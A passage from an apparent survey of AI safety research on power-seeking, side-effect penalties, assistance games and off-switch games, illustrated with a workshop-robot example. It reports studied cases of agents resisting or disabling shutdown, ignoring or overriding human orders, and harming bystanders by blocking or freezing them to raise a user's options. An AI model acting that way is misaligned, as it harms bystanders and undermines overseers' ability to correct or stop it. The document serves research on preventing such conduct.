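All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although neither had any reason to oppose the other's goals. With a short horizon, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more places to go. When the agents could not share a cell, the human had less POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the AI in the corridor was now in the way. Both agents preferred to keep their distance, which made the correlation less negative.

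With a long horizon, the same rule made things worse. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. This pattern appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9.

The experiment's design weakens the results in the first column. Each agent drew a separate random reward for every combination of positions, so the human's rewards changed whenever the AI moved, even when the AI couldn't get in the human's way. Most people don't care where a robot stands unless it is in their way. The corridor is better evidence, because there the AI gained by controlling a space that the human needed. Even so, the human had learned its policies without a trained AI around and couldn't adapt, and Harris and Suo describe their findings as examples, not a systematic study.

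### Scarce resources and shareable ones

Power doesn't have to be scarce. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a matter of competition when people want different things and won't give way.

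Resources also differ in whether one agent's use leaves less for others. Once the robot builds a plank into its table, nobody else can build with it, and only one person can use the bench at a time. But the robot can copy the workshop's wiring diagram without depriving anyone of it. A designer can leave the robot free to use resources like the diagram and penalize it only for destroying them, hiding them or restricting access to them.

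Tarsney notes that free information can't reduce what an ideal planner can achieve, because the planner can always ignore it and act as before. A robot can therefore safely help visitors by telling them where things are, as long as the visitors aren't competing. If two people want the last plank and only one knows where it is, that person is sure to get it. If the robot tells the other person too, the first person's chance might fall to a half.

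In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) observe that even when agents share a goal, training them only on the task can concentrate power in some of them. They argue for an objective that discourages this.

### What people want whatever else they want

The political philosopher John Rawls had reached a similar idea decades earlier. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, their talents or their aims in life. Rawls argues that they would ask for primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. These are basic rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that come with offices and positions, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He uses these goods to judge who is worst off, and allows inequalities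 in income and wealth only if they benefit that group.

The person behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" has much the same problem as the workshop robot's designer. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's list of primary goods isn't neutral, since the goods help with some ways of life more than others. Money, for example, is more useful to a collector than to a monk. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls instead defined primary goods as what citizens need to live as free and equal members of society, whether or not everyone wants them. A designer could likewise protect access to the storeroom because every member of the workshop is entitled to it, and that reason would still hold even if the designer found out that most visitors come to read.

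### The same goods, different abilities

Amartya Sen objected, first in a 1979 lecture titled "Equality of What?", that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A person who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than someone else to get around town, but if the two have the same income, comparing their incomes makes them look equally well off. Sen adds that needs also vary for reasons other than disability. How much food someone needs depends on body size, climate and whether they are pregnant, and what they need to appear in public without shame depends on local custom.

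Sen therefore proposes comparing people by their capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, moving around or taking part in community life. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen defines a person's capability set roughly as follows:

capability set = every f(c(x)), for each bundle of goods x the person can have and each way f they can use it

Here c(x) lists the useful characteristics of the goods, and f turns them into functionings. Two people with the same x can have very different capability sets because they can use it in different ways. The high shelf in the workshop is one example, and a power tool that only works for right-handed people is another. A capability set also includes options the person doesn't take. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten more.

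Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities and left that to public discussion, but Martha Nussbaum listed ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In the terms used earlier for AI objectives, these minimums are constraints rather than weights. The aim is to give people the capabilities and let them decide whether to use them.

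Rawls replied that primary goods already take account of some abilities. His theory starts with citizens who have the minimum capacities needed to take part in society throughout their lives, and it leaves illness and accidents to later laws, such as those on health care. Rawls also favored primary goods because anyone can check how rights and income are distributed, while a person's capability set is much harder to observe. His reply doesn't fully answer Sen, because a theory that postpones the hard cases gives little guidance on them.

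Thomas Pogge, a student of Rawls, offered a different defence in 2002. Officials who compensate people according to their capabilities have to rank them by their natural endowments, and anyone who wants help has to present themselves as worse endowed than others. A resource-based theory can avoid this if its standard is whether shared institutions suit the whole range of people who use them. For example, wheelchair users can enter a public building by a ramp without having to prove a disability.

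### A list to guard, or abilities to model

The robot's designer faces the same choice. Say the storeroom holds 12 planks, and the next person is equally likely to need none, two, four or ten. One penalty subtracts 1 point for each plank the robot uses. The other depends on the next person's average chance of success.

| What the robot does | Penalty for planks used | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
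| Uses none | 0 | 100% |
| Uses 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Uses 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Uses 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Uses none, but stacks them out of the visitor's reach | 0 | 25% |

The count penalizes the robot equally for the first plank, which nobody would have missed, and the third, which rules out the largest project. In the last row it gives no penalty, although every project that needs timber is now impossible. A measure based on ability gets all these cases right, but only because the designer knows what visitors might want to make and how high they can reach.

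Someone other than the robot can check the count, which is its great advantage. The workshop's manager can compare the planks in the rack with the log, whereas an error in the robot's model of visitors may never be found. Simple limits on use therefore seem better for countable things that people compete for, such as timber, computing time or meeting rooms. Many of the conflicts in ClashBench, where software agents completed their tasks at the expense of others, were over resources like these. A reservation system might have prevented some of them.

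Access is harder to count, but Pogge's ramp is an example of a simpler solution than modelling each visitor. The robot can hang the key on a low hook, where almost anyone can reach it. It still needs some idea of the range of people who use the workshop, but it doesn't have to predict who will come next.

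## How uncertainty about a person's goal makes an assistant keep options open

The low hook helps people the robot will never meet. When the robot works for someone in the room, it can watch them, ask them or wait for an instruction. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game. In that model, the assistant keeps options open because it expects to find out later which ones matter, so it needs no penalty for closing them.

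### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a person and a robot. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected total reward.

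The robot's objective is to serve the person, whatever θ turns out to be. If it sees the person make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In the paper's example, the person makes two office supplies in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 points and a staple at 0.48. If they considered only their own two items, they would make two paperclips. A robot that didn't expect them to be teaching would conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 points. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.04 points less, but a robot that expects teaching then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

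Many systems first learn a reward from people and then optimize it. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2021) that assistance games work better because a single policy does both. This lets the robot ask questions while it works and put off the steps that depend on the answers.

### Why an assistant waits

Suppose the workshop has one plank left, and its user wants either one long shelf or two short ones. The robot considers these equally likely. The user gets 1 point for every step in which the plank is in the form they want. Cutting it takes one step, and nobody can join the halves again. At γ = 0.9, a point at every step is worth 10 in total, so the robot's choices are worth the following, counted from the next step:

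| What the robot does | User wants a long shelf | User wants short shelves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the plank now | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Never cuts it | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Waits a step, learns the goal, then acts | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Waiting wins easily. In the meantime, the robot can sand the plank, which both designs need.

The robot keeps the plank whole because it expects to learn something that could change its decision. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make it wait. If it could never learn more, cutting and not cutting would tie at 5, and a 51% chance of short shelves would be enough for it to cut at once. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates the general result that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one.

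### A goal that arrives at a random time

Turner and colleagues worked out the general trade-off in their 2022 paper on side-effect regularization. In their delayed-specification game, the person's only action is to announce the complete reward function at a random step t. The assistant learns nothing about the goal before then, and afterwards it follows the best policy for that goal. They compare the assistant to cooks who prepare for a range of likely orders before a restaurant's first customer arrives.

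What should the assistant do before the announcement? Write R̄(s) for the reward of state s averaged over the goal distribution. The theorem gives the value of any earlier behaviour as:

(1 − γ) · expected Σ γ^i · R̄(sᵢ), summed over steps i from 0 to t, + expected γ^(t+1) · POWER(sₜ)

The first part is the assistant's average reward while it waits. The second part is its average ability to pursue the goals (POWER, as defined earlier) once it learns which one is right. If the announcement is very far off, the second part shrinks towards zero and only average reward matters. If all states have the same average reward, only POWER matters.

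The result becomes simpler when the person has the same chance p of announcing the goal at every step. The assistant is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − p)^i, and it then collects R̄(sᵢ). The announcement comes exactly at step i with probability (1 − p)^(i−1) · p. From there, the assistant can expect V̄(sᵢ), the optimal value averaged over goals. The starting state is the same whatever the assistant does, so we can leave it out and add up the rest:

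Σ γ^i · [ (1 − p)^i · R̄(sᵢ) + (1 − p)^(i−1) · p · V̄(sᵢ) ]

= Σ γ^i · (1 − p)^(i−1) · [ (1 − p) · R̄(sᵢ) + p · V̄(sᵢ) ]

The assistant should therefore behave as if it had an ordinary task with this reward and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

This makes the problem much easier to solve, because problems with hidden information are generally far harder than ordinary Markov decision processes. A designer who knows only that a correction will take ten steps on average can set p to 1/10.

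For the plank, R′ implies that the robot cuts before it learns the goal if the probability of short shelves is above (1 + 9p)/(2 + 9p):

| Chance of learning the goal at each step | Robot cuts without waiting above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 100% | 91% |

A robot that rarely hears from its user is therefore barely more careful than one that never does.

### How close this comes to a penalty

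Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution so that it looks like a side-effect penalty:

reward(sᵢ) = R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · [ V̄ after doing nothing for i steps − V̄(sᵢ) ]

The weight p/(1 − p) plays the role of λ. At p = 0.1 it is 1/9, and at p = 0.5 it is 1. This gives designers a reason to choose one weight over another, which the original penalties did not.

The match is only partial. The value of doing nothing is the same whatever the assistant does, so unlike a real baseline, it does not affect which behaviour is best. Without a real baseline, the sushi problem from the first section can return. The formula also rewards gains and penalizes losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes both. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution of the game.

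They tested whether attainable utility preservation does well in the game anyway. In two gridworlds, an agent with the penalty and a plain agent each acted for ten steps, and then the true goal arrived. The score was the reward up to that point plus the most an agent could still get afterwards. One gridworld was the puzzle with a box that the agent can push into a corner. In the other, a person paces back and forth, and the side effect is bumping into them. The table shows the advantage of the agent with the penalty:

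| | Box | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals where it scored higher, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
| Mean advantage over the random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage over the random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage if the goal is to do the task without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage if the goal is the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

Keeping options open helped with most random goals in the world with the box. In the one with the pacing person, it helped about as often as it hurt, and the mean effect was positive only because of some large gains. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ. One possible reason is that a box stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach for good, while bumping into somebody may leave most states reachable and so have little effect on whether random goals can be achieved.

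The last two rows are the better evidence for the method. The agent with the penalty did far better when people disliked the side effect and lost little when they wanted it, because the agent could still cause the side effect later.

### Options that depend on the assistant

Like the penalties in the first section, V̄ measures only what the assistant can achieve. The person in the delayed-specification game can't change the world, so V̄ doesn't include their abilities.

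Suppose the workshop robot keeps the key in its pocket and opens the storeroom whenever its user asks. The user can no longer get timber without the robot, but by this measure they have lost nothing, so the robot has no reason to walk the 3 extra steps to the hook.

The general assistance game lets the person act, so a robot that expects its user to fetch their own timber has a reason to leave the key within reach. But the robot can also promptly open the door itself. Both solutions give the same shared reward, and opening the door may take less effort, even though it makes the user dependent on the robot.

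Turner and colleagues also warn about an assistant that builds up its own POWER around people. It might prevent them from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or it might move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to reduce dependence on their power-based robot. The designer makes the robot assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even against people. In a simpler version for the key, the robot assumes a 5% chance that it will be out of order when someone needs the storeroom. If the three goals are equally likely, keeping the key then lowers the average chance of success by 2/3 × 5%, or 1/30. Spending 3 steps to return it is therefore worthwhile only if a success is worth more than 90 steps.

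### Why the caution fades

The robot also stops keeping options open when it is confident enough about the goal. In the plank table, it cuts at once when it is more than 91% sure, even if it will certainly learn the goal at the next step. The off-switch game isolates this effect of confidence.

In this game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, who knows U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A person who always chooses correctly allows it exactly when U is positive. Compared with the robot's next best choice, waiting gains:

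the smaller of E[ max(U, 0) ] and E[ max(−U, 0) ]

The gain from waiting can never be negative, so a robot with this objective has no reason to disable its off-switch. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, as long as being switched off carries information about which it is. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

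To see the fading, suppose the action is worth 1 if the robot is right about the goal and −1 if it is wrong. The last column is for a person who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain from waiting, perfect judge | Gain from waiting, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.05 |

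In this example, a robot that favours acting defers only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the person's goal has a reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational. They think not deferring is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch.

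The pattern doesn't depend on these simple numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the model firmer game-theoretic foundations, and notes again that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer.

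Fading is desirable when the robot's confidence is justified, because without fading the robot would never cut the plank. The danger is confidence that comes from a wrong prior or a wrong model of the user, which the next section covers. One response is to take the stop command out of the inference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. Under that rule, the user's option to stop the robot would not shrink as the robot learned what the user wanted.

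### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that a robot may act without asking even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has code that should delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs but not which version the code is for, and the assistant knows the reverse. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

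| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve only on the new version, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, but old code sometimes runs where the person would have refused it.

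If the person and the assistant could share everything they knew, the person could make every decision at no loss. But Garber and colleagues construct cases where giving the person more information, or giving the two a limited way to communicate, makes the assistant defer less. The models also assume there is no penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, the robot in the previous table would stop asking a perfect judge once it was more than 98% sure.

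### Inference compared with penalties

| | Whose prospects count | What the designer must supply | When the protection lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The user's, with the assistant's help | Possible goals, their probabilities, and how the user acts with each | Once the assistant is sure, or expects to learn nothing more |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's own | Auxiliary goals, a baseline and a weight | When the task reward outweighs the penalty |
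| Considerate reward | Those of everyone on the designer's list | Value functions, their probabilities and a weight | When the agent's effort outweighs the bonus |

The first column shows the main difference for this topic. A bystander is not a player in the assistance game and matters only as far as the user cares about them. If the robot correctly concludes that its user doesn't care who comes next, its best policy may be to leave with the key. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be interesting to extend the game to groups of people with competing objectives, but their version includes only one person.

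An assistant that infers the user's goal becomes more willing to cut the plank when the user picks up a saw and marks the middle. A fixed penalty on irreversible changes stays the same, so a robot with that penalty cuts the plank only if the task reward happens to exceed it. Inference therefore wastes less effort preserving options that nobody wants. There is usually much less evidence about the goals of a stranger who arrives after the robot has left.

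Critics of goal inference think it requires too much. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that the assistant needs a model of the person's reward, and that slight errors in a reward function can lead to directly harmful behaviour. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games require a true utility function that the robot can identify, while people's goals change and their behaviour may not reveal them. These problems are serious for an assistant that has to consider every possible goal, but they matter less when a user wants one of two shelves and can say which. Goal inference beat empowerment in the gridworld with two candidate goals described earlier.

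### What researchers can now solve

For years, the main practical objection was that nobody could compute good policies for anything but toy problems, because finding the best joint policy for two agents with different information is, in general, extremely hard. The 2016 paper made the problem easier by showing that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by another exponential factor. The simulated people in its larger problems did teach the robot. Even so, experiments typically had around ten possible goals or fewer.

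Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either one makes a mistake. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures.

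The first three columns below come from tests with a simulated person. The last is the average rating that real players gave for helpfulness, out of 5:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
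| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Some of the assistant's behaviour fits the theory well. It can dig a foundation early, which requires little knowledge of the plan, and when a player breaks one or two misplaced blocks, it removes others like them. But players can undo almost everything in this game with a few moves, so the results are weak evidence of how such an assistant would treat a plank it could cut only once.

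Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made learning easier. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that incentive, since a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

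People's goals also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for a game repeated over T rounds, in which the preference may change each round. The person sees the preference and acts, and the assistant responds to the action alone. The benchmark for their total reward is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Any shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so with 16 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round halves. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the same increase in rounds cuts the average shortfall to a quarter.

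No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The preferences must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they might if an assistant influences what its user wants. Each round in this model starts afresh, so the assistant cannot close off later options. The algorithms solve the problem of how the assistant and user learn to understand each other, but combining them with irreversible actions would take further work.

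### Between assisting and empowering

Heitzig and Potham suggest a scale with the assistance game at one end and their own approach at the other. In the intermediate version, the robot weights each possible goal by how likely it seems, rather than counting them all equally, and revises those beliefs as it watches the person. The designer sets how fast it learns and how fast it unlearns.

While the plank is whole, the user's capability is 1 for a long shelf and 0.9 for short ones, because cutting takes a step. Once the plank is cut in half, these values are 0 and 1. With equal weights, the sum of squares is 1.81 for the whole plank and 1 for the halves, so by this measure the robot does better to leave the plank alone until the user asks. If the robot believes with probability q that the user wants short shelves and weights the squares accordingly, the sums are 1 − 0.19q for the whole plank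 and q for the halves, and cutting scores higher once q is above 84%. If the robot starts out 99% sure that the user wants short shelves but sees no new evidence, and its belief moves a tenth of the way back to even odds each day, it is 82% sure after four days, and keeping the plank whole scores higher again.

Unlearning therefore gives a designer some control over the fading deference seen in the off-switch game, but the robot also forgets things that are still true and has to ask again.

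An assistant designed to empower people can also pose risks. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks for confirmation because orders can be mistakes. In their example, with a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, it acts after an order and one confirmation. But for most settings of their model, it would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It would usually leave a pause button working.

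Heitzig and Potham suggest the intermediate approach only as an idea for future research and do not test it. It looks promising for bystanders because their formula measures each person's power separately, then combines the results in a way that favours people with little power. At one setting (ξ = 3), if everyone has 1 bit of power, no gain to seven other people can make up for one person losing theirs. A designer could let the robot learn quickly about its user while keeping all goals open for strangers. The robot could then cut the plank once it had good evidence, and still hang up the key when it left.

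## What goes wrong when the model of other people is wrong

The robot needs a model of the people it affects in order to cut the plank for its user and still hang up the key for strangers. The model covers who these people are, what they might want, what they can do and know, and how they choose. Any part of it can be wrong, and some errors make the robot careless while others make it waste effort. The worst errors make it harm people while trying to help them.

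### A person left out

If a person isn't in the robot's model, the robot gives no weight to their prospects and will take things from them for even a tiny gain to somebody in the model. Yang and colleagues studied this problem with assistants trained to increase one user's choices while a bystander shared the same space.

Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small gridworlds with walls, movable boxes and two simulated people. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal, and in some grids must fetch a key first. Both can stand on the goal at once, so they aren't competing, but they can't walk through each other or move the boxes. The researchers first trained both people alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which never saw anyone's goal.

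The assistant maximized one of the four measures described earlier (approximate empowerment, variance, state counting or entropy) for the user alone. There were also four environments:

| Environment | What the assistant can do | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | Frees the user by pushing a box that shuts the bystander in a hallway |
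| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes | Helps the user less, but harms the bystander about as much |
| Move Any | Move any box from a distance | Harms the bystander again, although it has no body to get in the way |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | Freezes the bystander more and more often as training goes on |

All four objectives raised the user's influence and lowered the bystander's in every environment. In the first environment, harming the bystander didn't help the user, who would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back, but its objective gave it no reason to.

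The researchers never rewarded the assistant for freezing anyone. It learned to freeze a bystander only because this raised its measure of the user's choices, probably by stopping the bystander from moving into the user's path.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first environment by moving the key and the goals, and trained the assistant with the empowerment objective in each. In 106 of them, the user gained empowerment while the bystander lost it. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The harm therefore hardly depends on what people want, but the experiment doesn't measure how common it is, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The harm requires a bottleneck, such as a narrow hallway, and the researchers built one in. The bystander also couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or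 complain about it, as a real person would.

The obvious fix is to add the bystander to the objective. When the assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment in the 106 layouts, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of them and stayed close to its level with a random assistant in the rest. The bystander's reward went up, but the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that ignored the bystander. In the one layout the paper describes in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The researchers tried only equal weights, and for their fix to work, the assistant must know who is present and what each person can do.

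This kind of error is easy to miss because the assistant's own score rises as the harm gets worse. Yang and colleagues found it because they measured the bystander's empowerment and reward separately.

### A goal that is missing or too unlikely

A goal missing from the list is still partly protected if it needs the same things as a goal on the list. If the workshop's designer forgets about repairs, the robot still has a reason to return the key, because builders need it too. Its thresholds for using the shelf and the hook rise only from 3 and 6 to 4 and 8. But if the designer forgets that someone might leave a varnished chair to dry, the robot may sweep the floor and cover the chair in dust. An unnecessary goal on the list can make the robot too cautious. If the list includes a visitor who collects sawdust, the robot may leave the floor dirty for no reason.

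If the robot's model leaves out the user's goal, the robot may also stop following orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions in each round. The robot can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person would prefer and do that instead. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot with the right model eventually does better than one that always obeys.

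The person cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of them, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Suppose the user tells the workshop robot to lay a plank by the window to dry, but the robot's model covers only tidiness and walking distance. The robot then takes the order for a mistake and puts the plank back in the rack. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

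Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Almost any sensible order is the best choice for some set of preferences, so a robot that infers the preferences that best explain a single order should nearly always agree with it. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

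Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programming error can have the same effect (CIRL is the original name for assistance games). An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, depending on what the person wants. A sign error has a 10% chance of making the assistant count the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The person therefore loses 50 points 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points, they are better off without the assistant, however they give orders.

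Carey then adds an off-switch that the person can use after the assistant has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs:

| Design | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey the switch | Negative, because the faulty assistant ignores it |
| The program forces the assistant to obey | 0.9 |
| The same, but the assistant can avoid the switch | Negative |
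| It can avoid the switch, but gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it shuts down even when it works properly |
| It can avoid the switch, but shutting down is worth as much to it as carrying on | Positive if avoiding the switch has a small cost for the assistant, negative if it brings a small gain |

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it thinks the person knows something that it doesn't. Carey's faulty assistant is sure that the risky action is good whatever the person wants, so no order can change its decision. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend only on one small, verified part of the program being correct.

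The robot can also get stuck when its list of goals is correct but its starting probabilities are not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks. With two blocks in place, the shape the person wants needs two more at the side. The only other shape on the robot's list needs one at the side and one on top.

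Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure of the wrong shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wrong shape would make the same move half the time, so the robot's belief in the right shape rises only from 20% to 33%. The robot then puts a block on top, completing the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't prevent it from completing that shape.

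Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. Somebody who wanted the other shape could have put a block on top without losing progress, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The robot then identifies the right shape whatever it believed at the start. This works only if each goal has its own signal that doesn't set the task back, and if the person chooses signals almost perfectly. The method has been tested only in this example, with a simulated person.

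### Wrong abilities

A robot that overrates people's abilities is careless, like the tall robot that leaves the key on a high shelf. It would be natural to expect a robot that underrates them to be too careful, but it can be careless as well. Suppose the workshop robot has a caring coefficient of 4 and wrongly assumes that nobody can reach the shelf:

| Where the key ends up | Robot's total if half the visitors can reach the shelf | Robot's total if nobody can |
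|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 1 | 1 |
| On a high shelf | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| In the robot's pocket | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A robot has no reason to protect an option that it thinks people can't use. Here, the robot uses the shelf if its estimate is right but keeps the key if its estimate is pessimistic, because the shelf then seems no more useful to visitors than the robot's pocket, and the hook is still too far away.

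Wrong assumptions about people's abilities also distort what a robot learns from watching them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

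Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in gridworlds with lava. A simulated person chose the best route available to them, and a robot tried to infer their preferences from that choice while assuming a different set of available routes. The last column shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set:

| Routes the robot assumes the person had | Did the person really have the best route? | Robot's confidence | Average loss |
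|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too high | 0.00 |
| Too many | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | Varies | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. A few extreme cases, with losses of up to 24.7, account for the high average in the last row. In the worst cases, the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad one. If all the other routes the robot thinks they had are shorter and cross less lava, it concludes that they like lava and long walks, when they actually dislike both.

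The error is easy to detect when a person does something the robot's model rules out. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. But the model allows the shopper's choice, so that choice doesn't reveal the error.

### Wrong beliefs

In the kitchen experiments, a robot that assumed people could see everything moved their things freely. A robot that assumed people knew nothing would instead leave notes telling them that doors are open when they already know. Such errors also matter for shutdown. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will respect a shutdown request. One condition is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Otherwise, it may attribute a justified request to the person's ignorance.

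People can also be wrong about how the world works, and a robot that doesn't realize this will misread their goals. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) collected data from ten people playing a lunar lander game. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were experts could conclude that they meant to land where they crashed.

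How accurate does the model have to be? Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even a tiny error can be disastrous. When actions are continuous, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal is very different from the one the robot infers. However, this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove a much more encouraging result:

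expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) · average difference between real and assumed behaviour

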